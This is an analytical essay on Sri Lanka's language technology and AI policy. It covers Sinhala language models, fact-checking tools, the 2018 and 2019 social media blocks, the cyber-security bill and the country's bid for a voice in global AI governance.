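LIRNEasia showed a trial version of Dissect to journalists and fact-checkers in Colombo, assigned two staff members to test its usability and scalability, and planned a public launch for mid-2024. The Asia Foundation's *South Asia Grants Program Utilizes Artificial Intelligence for Effective Fact-Checking* (2024) mentions feedback from users but gives no results. LIRNEasia's *fact checking Archives* cover a survey of 2,610 news consumers and an experiment on ways to counter misinformation, but no evaluation of Dissect. So it is unknown whether the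 tool saves fact-checkers time. A simple trial could settle that by giving the same Sinhala articles to fact-checkers with and without the tool, then comparing how long they took and which claims they missed.

Even a good result would leave two problems that LIRNEasia raises in *Exploring AI in fact-checking* (2024). Fact-checkers often notice a false story only after it has gone viral, and Dissect starts working only when someone pastes in a link. Fact-checkers also need reliable facts to check claims against, and machine-readable open data is scarce in the Global South.

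### Models anyone can download

The LSE post describes the corporations' computing power as "unreplicable", and publishing text doesn't help anyone else match it. Okolo and Raji put the cost of training prominent models in the millions of dollars and cite a forecast of $1 billion by 2027. Sri Lankan universities can't pay that, but they can start from a model that someone else has paid to train. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further.

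A team that included de Silva did this at the University of Moratuwa, near Colombo. In *SinLlama*, Aravinda, Sirajudeen and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, and added Sinhala pieces to the vocabulary it uses to split text. They then continued its training on 10 million Sinhala sentences, so it kept much of what it had already learned. SinLlama classified Sinhala text better than the original, according to Frontpage.lk's *SinLlama*, and the team made both the model and the dataset free to use.

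Another Sri Lankan team trained its model on only two graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI. The Morning's *SL AI research team trains working Sinhala LLM* (2026) reports that the model scored 4.5 out of 5 in a blind evaluation, against 1 for the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Training it on two processors answers the objection about computing power for this kind of work, but the comparison overstates the model's advantage because Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and was a poor choice for Sinhala. In the test by Muthugala and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4, which anyone can download, did as well in Sinhala as in English without being retrained by a Sri Lankan team. A local team that wants a capable model may now do better to start with Gemma and work on romanised Sinhala, Sri Lankan Tamil and local knowledge.

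People with the right skills need not be in Sri Lanka either. Ranasinghe, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, who wrote *Sinhala Encoder-only Language Models and Evaluation* (2025), built their Sinhala models at universities in Britain, Germany and Luxembourg. Their work helps anyone who wants a Sinhala tool, but it does less to build the expertise Wijeratne hopes for in Sri Lanka.

Downloadable models reduce the dependence he worried about. Meta could shut down CrowdTangle for everyone, but it cannot take back a copy of Llama that sits on a computer in Moratuwa, or see what people type into it. Users can also change suppliers. In Muthugala and colleagues' test, three of the four models that scored highest in Sinhala are downloadable, and two of those three are Chinese. Daily FT's *Roar Global introduces Sri Lanka’s first AI gateway* (2026) describes a local service that offers more than 200 models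 through one platform. This should make switching easier, although the gateway becomes another intermediary.

Sri Lankans still depend on foreign companies for the next model. If Google or the Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, existing copies would keep working but would fall behind. The chips also come from abroad. Developers rarely publish all their training data, so a local team cannot easily find out what a model learned about Sri Lanka or from whom. Independent.lk's *Sri Lanka Achieves AI Milestone* calls Chat2Find, an open model for Sinhala, Tamil and English, "sovereign", but the term implies more independence than a country in this position can have.

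LIRNEasia held a public panel in Colombo on 3 November 2026 on how to develop language models for local languages, after a closed roundtable on misinformation (Ameresekere 2026, *Roundtable Discussion on AI, Media and Misinformation*). Such models could help a ministry sort citizens' letters or a newspaper check a rumour. They are less help with the problem Wijeratne began with in 2018, hate speech on Facebook. A team in Colombo could build an excellent detector of Sinhala hate speech and run it on its own computers, but only Meta can connect it to Facebook and take the posts down.

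## What governments such as Sri Lanka's can and should do

A government can block Facebook, but only Meta can remove individual posts. Sri Lankan officials saw blocking the site during the anti-Muslim riots of March 2018 as a last resort. According to BuzzFeed News' *We Had To Stop Facebook*, officials, researchers and campaigners had been asking the company since 2013 to enforce its own rules in the country. Harin Fernando, the telecommunications minister, complained that it took three or four months to reply. Facebook reportedly had only two moderators who spoke Sinhala, both abroad. The Centre for Policy Alternatives, a Sri Lankan think tank, had warned the company about 20 hate groups nearly four years before the riots, and 16 were still on the site at the end of March 2018.

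### Whether the 2018 block worked

Wijeratne found that Facebook activity during the block was about the same as in January and February, before the violence near Kandy. Many people had installed virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around a local block by routing a user's traffic through another country. He told BuzzFeed News that the block was "about as useful as a one-legged man in an ass-kicking contest". A separate study by Ray Serrato also found that many people used VPNs, according to Global Voices' *Government actions in Sri Lanka Easter bombings raise the question* (2019).

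The finding is weaker than the joke suggests. Wijeratne told Snip a year later, in *In the aftermath of Easter Sunday’s attacks, researchers criticize Sri Lanka’s block*, that activity had fallen only to its level before the violence. So it had apparently risen during the riots and then dropped, which is roughly what a government trying to calm a riot would want. The drop may have come from the block or from the riots dying down, and comparing totals can't distinguish the two. A count of posts also doesn't measure how many people saw each one.

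One official estimated that nearly three million Sri Lankans kept using social media through VPNs, according to a New York Times figure cited in Newton's *Blocking social networks after terrorist attacks can do more harm than good*. Facebook had about six million users in the country, so the block may have shut out around half of them. It probably shut out ordinary users more than extremists. The technology writer Nalaka Gunawardene pointed out, in an interview in BuzzFeed News' *Banning Social Media In The Wake Of The Sri Lanka Attacks*, that extremist groups knew how to use VPNs and the average user did not.

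Wijeratne's measure also doesn't account for the government's other purpose, which was to frighten Facebook. Fernando thought the company would worry about other countries copying the block. The block got Facebook's attention more effectively than five years of requests had. The company sent what officials and campaigners called its highest-level delegation yet, and the government lifted the block hours after the meetings. By Fernando's account, Facebook agreed to deal directly with two government offices, which would flag incitement to violence and translate it into English. Facebook didn't confirm that arrangement, but it promised more Sinhala moderators.

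Because of it, families in Kandy had trouble finding out whether relatives were safe, and small businesses lost touch with their customers. Wijeratne said the damage to tourism and online shops was significant but admitted that his evidence was anecdotal.

A survey by LIRNEasia, Wijeratne's employer, found social media users less troubled by blocking than he was. Ada Derana's *Social media users say ‘OK’ to blocking during times of unrest* (2019) reports that 58 percent of them thought it right to block social media or the internet during national unrest, while 26 percent disagreed. Of those who remembered the 2018 block, 64 percent said it had no impact. That fits his view that the block was easy to evade, but it also makes the block look less harmful.

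### The Easter block

The government had a weaker case for blocking social media in April 2019. The president's office said false reports were spreading, and the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) notes that officials meant to keep the block until they had finished their investigations. But they imposed it soon after the bombings, and nobody could tell which reports they meant, according to CNN's *Sri Lanka's social media ban won't solve its misinformation problem* (2019). The government had also ignored several warnings of the attacks, so it had something to gain from less public discussion.

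The argument for acting early was still serious. One Colombo resident told the Guardian that open networks could have let people organise riots against Muslims. That fear proved reasonable, because mobs attacked mosques and Muslim-owned shops in May, about two weeks after the government restored the platforms. Columbia Journalism Review's *After bombings, Sri Lanka is caught between the good and evil* (2019) records that some Sri Lankan journalists accepted the blocks on security grounds.

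Wijeratne argued against the block in his Slate essay, *The Social Media Block Isn't Helping Sri Lanka*, and to foreign reporters throughout that week. He told BuzzFeed News that a handful of people with close political ties owned the country's media. During the constitutional crisis of October 2018, supporters of the former president Mahinda Rajapaksa seized state newspapers and forced a state television station off the air. Wijeratne learned of the crisis from WhatsApp and Twitter 15 minutes before it was on television. Blocking those services therefore left people with the news sources that politicians controlled most easily. He thought American commentators who praised the block as a blow against Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had missed this. In tweets quoted in The Irish Times' *Social media ban deepens sense of isolation in times of tragedy*, he reminded them that Sri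 Lanka's violence was older than the internet and that print media still fed much of the race hatred.

He also thought the block failed to achieve its purpose. Rumours about further bombs and poisoned water kept spreading, and the block started a new one, that the police would arrest anyone caught with a VPN. He told Snip that a government that wanted a block to work would have to build a "great firewall" and spend millions of dollars, as China had. Jan Rydzak of Stanford University found that violent protest in India rose after shutdowns, which also suggests they don't work, but the evidence is hard to interpret because officials tend to order shutdowns when they already expect violence.

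Wijeratne told CNN that the government should have stayed on top of the rumours and checked them aggressively. This advice is hard to square with his distrust of official news. A frightened Muslim family had little reason to believe a denial from ministers who had just failed to stop the bombers. Watchdog, the group he founded that week, was better placed to do the checking, and its method suggests a smaller role for the state. Volunteers telephoned the police, journalists and people living near the supposed incident, according to a press report that Sri Lanka Foundation reposted. The police could have helped, at very little cost, by keeping someone on duty to answer such calls in Sinhala, Tamil and English.

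### The cyber-security bill

In March 2019 the minister Ajith Perera said a bill against hacking would go to parliament within three months, according to The Sunday Times' *Sri Lanka introduces new legislation to protect people from cyber attacks*. The government invited comments on the draft in May. Experts in the report that Sri Lanka Foundation reposted warned that the government might be using the turmoil to pass new laws, though this bill predated the turmoil.

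The bill would have set up a national agency to protect "critical information infrastructure", the computers whose failure would endanger public health, safety, the economy or the work of government. Wijeratne quoted the clause defining these systems and objected that it covered even private companies' computers, so the agency could "bust down" those companies' doors. The clause did require the agency to recommend a system and the minister to designate it, but this was a weak safeguard because it gave the decision to a politician. The clause also allowed the government to prescribe "any other criteria" later, so nobody reading it could know which systems it would eventually cover.

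Covering private companies was still sensible. Dialog, a private company, had more than 13 million mobile subscribers in 2018, and a law that left it out would have protected rather little. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act of 2018 also covers privately owned systems. A magistrate's warrant before any entry, a closed list of criteria and a right of appeal would have dealt with most of the danger Wijeratne saw, while still letting the agency do its job.

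The government published a new version in August 2023. LIRNEasia, which Wijeratne had left by then, had commented on the first draft and now sent more comments. Its *Evaluating policy influence* (2023) examines how many of the earlier comments the government had adopted. The new version had not settled the main question, how to define critical infrastructure, and LIRNEasia (2023) objected to the definition again. It also objected to the make-up of the proposed regulator and to a rule requiring firms that sell security services to be accredited.

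Later still, a deputy minister told The Morning that the new act "will create" the regulator, so parliament had not yet passed the act. He reasonably wanted a regulator because the existing monitoring centre can see that an organisation runs its systems without proper security but has no power to make it improve. Critics in another article in The Morning were still worried about the breadth of the regulator's powers and its links with the military. The bill refers repeatedly to a Defence Cyber Command Act of 2023 that the public has not been able to read.

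### Too little skill or too much power

Regulatory capacity means the staff, skills, money and legal powers a state needs to make rules and enforce them well. A government that lacks it can still do harm, and Wijeratne stresses this harm in his comments on the blocks and the bill. He calls the Easter block undemocratic before he calls it ineffective. Others at LIRNEasia have said more about the shortage of skill. When a later bill proposed a commission that could order posts taken down, LIRNEasia predicted that it would be "ill-resourced like most regulatory bodies" and would act too late to stop something like the live-streamed massacre in Christchurch. Sri Lanka got such a commission in 2024 under its Online Safety Act.

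The Telecommunications Regulatory Commission, which carries out the blocks, shows how the two problems make each other worse. In 2018 its chairman was the president's secretary, according to Freedom House's *Sri Lanka*. The commission had blocked 13 websites between 2015 and 2017, at least four with the president's office involved, and no internet provider is known to have challenged an order. During the Kandy riots, Wijeratne's own blog became unreachable through one provider. The next year's edition of *Sri Lanka* adds that the president put the commission under the Ministry of Defence in March 2019, a month before the Easter block, and that some providers blocked social media twice more in May.

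Such a regulator can easily resort to blocking, which takes almost no expertise. Finding the few hundred posts that call for arson and getting Facebook to remove them within the hour takes Sinhala and Tamil readers, legal knowledge and a contact at the company. Without these, a regulator can only block everything or do nothing. Better training would give the regulator more options, but it could also improve its ability to conduct surveillance, for which the government was seeking Israeli and Chinese technology in 2019. Spending aid money on training is therefore risky unless the regulator is independent.

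A 2007 act already banned advocating racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. The Centre for Policy Alternatives said in 2019 that Sri Lanka had never prosecuted anyone for hate speech. That same year, the authorities used the act against an award-winning writer over a short story. In Digana, residents showed BuzzFeed News videos of police standing by as mobs filled the streets. The government had no good claim to wider powers over everyone else when it would not enforce the law against the rioters.

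### What Wijeratne would have governments do

Wijeratne argues that governments should pay for basic language resources before they buy clever applications, and that platforms should share data with local researchers. He would let machines sort routine cases but have people handle the exceptions and check automated decisions. His remark about the firewall implies that he also wants governments to ask for what is feasible. He does not appear to have published a comparable programme for AI policy since 2021, so these recommendations come from texts about language software and social media.

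The advice on language has the best evidence behind it, some of it from Iceland. The country has fewer than 400,000 people, too few for any company to have built much for them unprompted. From 2019 the Icelandic government funded a national programme to produce corpora, speech data and basic tools and publish them openly. OpenAI later worked with Icelanders to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. Iceland is far richer than Sri Lanka, but Sinhala has around 40 times as many speakers as Icelandic to share the cost.

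Sri Lanka could legally require the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying certain risks to the public, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does. This would be much safer than depending on one helpful employee at Facebook, as LIRNEasia had to. But Meta might not comply for the sake of six or seven million users, and the only sanction readily available to the government would be to block its platforms again.

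Sri Lanka has put part of the advice about human checking into law. Its Personal Data Protection Act of 2022 gives people the right to request a review of some decisions that a machine made alone. But in March 2025, days before the Act's main provisions were due to take effect, the government postponed them. Such a right does little until there is an office whose staff can examine automated decisions and overrule them.

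### From white paper to datasets

Sri Lanka's government drafted its AI plans quickly, publishing a white paper in March 2024 and a draft national strategy that July. After a change of government, the advisory committee Wijeratne sat on lasted only a few months in 2025 before permanent agencies took over its work. The handover was probably right, because a corpus needs somebody to update it every year, whoever is in office.

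Wijeratne's advice on language has progressed furthest. The agencies inherited projects that included datasets for Sinhala and Tamil, but a listed project is still far from a corpus that a student in Jaffna can download. Wijeratne and colleagues wanted universities to share this work. An open licence and a yearly budget for upkeep would be better signs of progress than another strategy.

Sri Lankan researchers lost a source of platform data when Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool that had supplied Wijeratne's Facebook corpora, a month after the government's draft strategy came out.

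### A seat at the table

In July 2026 Sri Lanka called for an equal voice in making global rules for AI. The demand is fair, since Sri Lankans have to live with systems whose makers and regulators are almost all in other countries. But an equal voice would do less to fix the failures Wijeratne describes than it might seem.

The EU's act makes the largest platforms publish how many moderators they have for each of the Union's official languages, including Maltese, which has about half a million speakers. A similar rule for Sinhala, which had two moderators, would have exposed the shortage years before the riots. Maltese speakers got this rule because Malta belongs to a market of some 450 million people that is too valuable for Facebook to leave, not through an equal vote at the United Nations. This supports the suggestion, in the 2019 essay Wijeratne co-wrote, that small countries bargain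 through regional blocs. But the bloc the essay names is ASEAN, to which Sri Lanka does not belong, and the South Asian equivalent has not held a summit since 2014.

The government would also get a seat at a global forum, and half of Wijeratne's complaint is about the government. In 1980 Sri Lanka joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and pass on information, but this did not prevent any of the blocks. Sri Lankan diplomats could use the forum to demand moderators, access to data for researchers and money for corpora, but they are unlikely to demand limits on their own ministers.

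The phrase "Global South" also leaves unclear whom such a seat would represent. Evani Radiya-Dixit and Angèle Christin, drawing on 20 interviews, object that the term hides differences between and within countries. The differences between countries limit how widely Wijeratne's argument applies. Like Sri Lanka, India shuts down the internet, and it does so more often than any other country, but it has so many Facebook users that the company has to listen to it. Advice that suits Sri Lanka's government may therefore be too cautious for India's. Wijeratne's findings about Sinhala do not depend on whether Sri Lanka is grouped with India or Brazil.

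Differences within countries are more awkward for him because they affect his own evidence. His Facebook corpora favour Sinhala, the majority's language. Freedom House put digital literacy in 2017 at 55 percent in the towns but 16 percent among the Up-Country Tamils, whose families came from southern India and whom the state once made stateless. A Sinhala chatbot at a government office would not help them. Language also played a part in the violence at Ampara, in the east, shortly before the Kandy riots. Sinhala-speaking customers accused a Muslim restaurant owner of putting sterilisation pills in their food. According to Freedom House, he nodded without understanding the question, because he spoke Tamil. They filmed him, and the video spread across Facebook as a confession.
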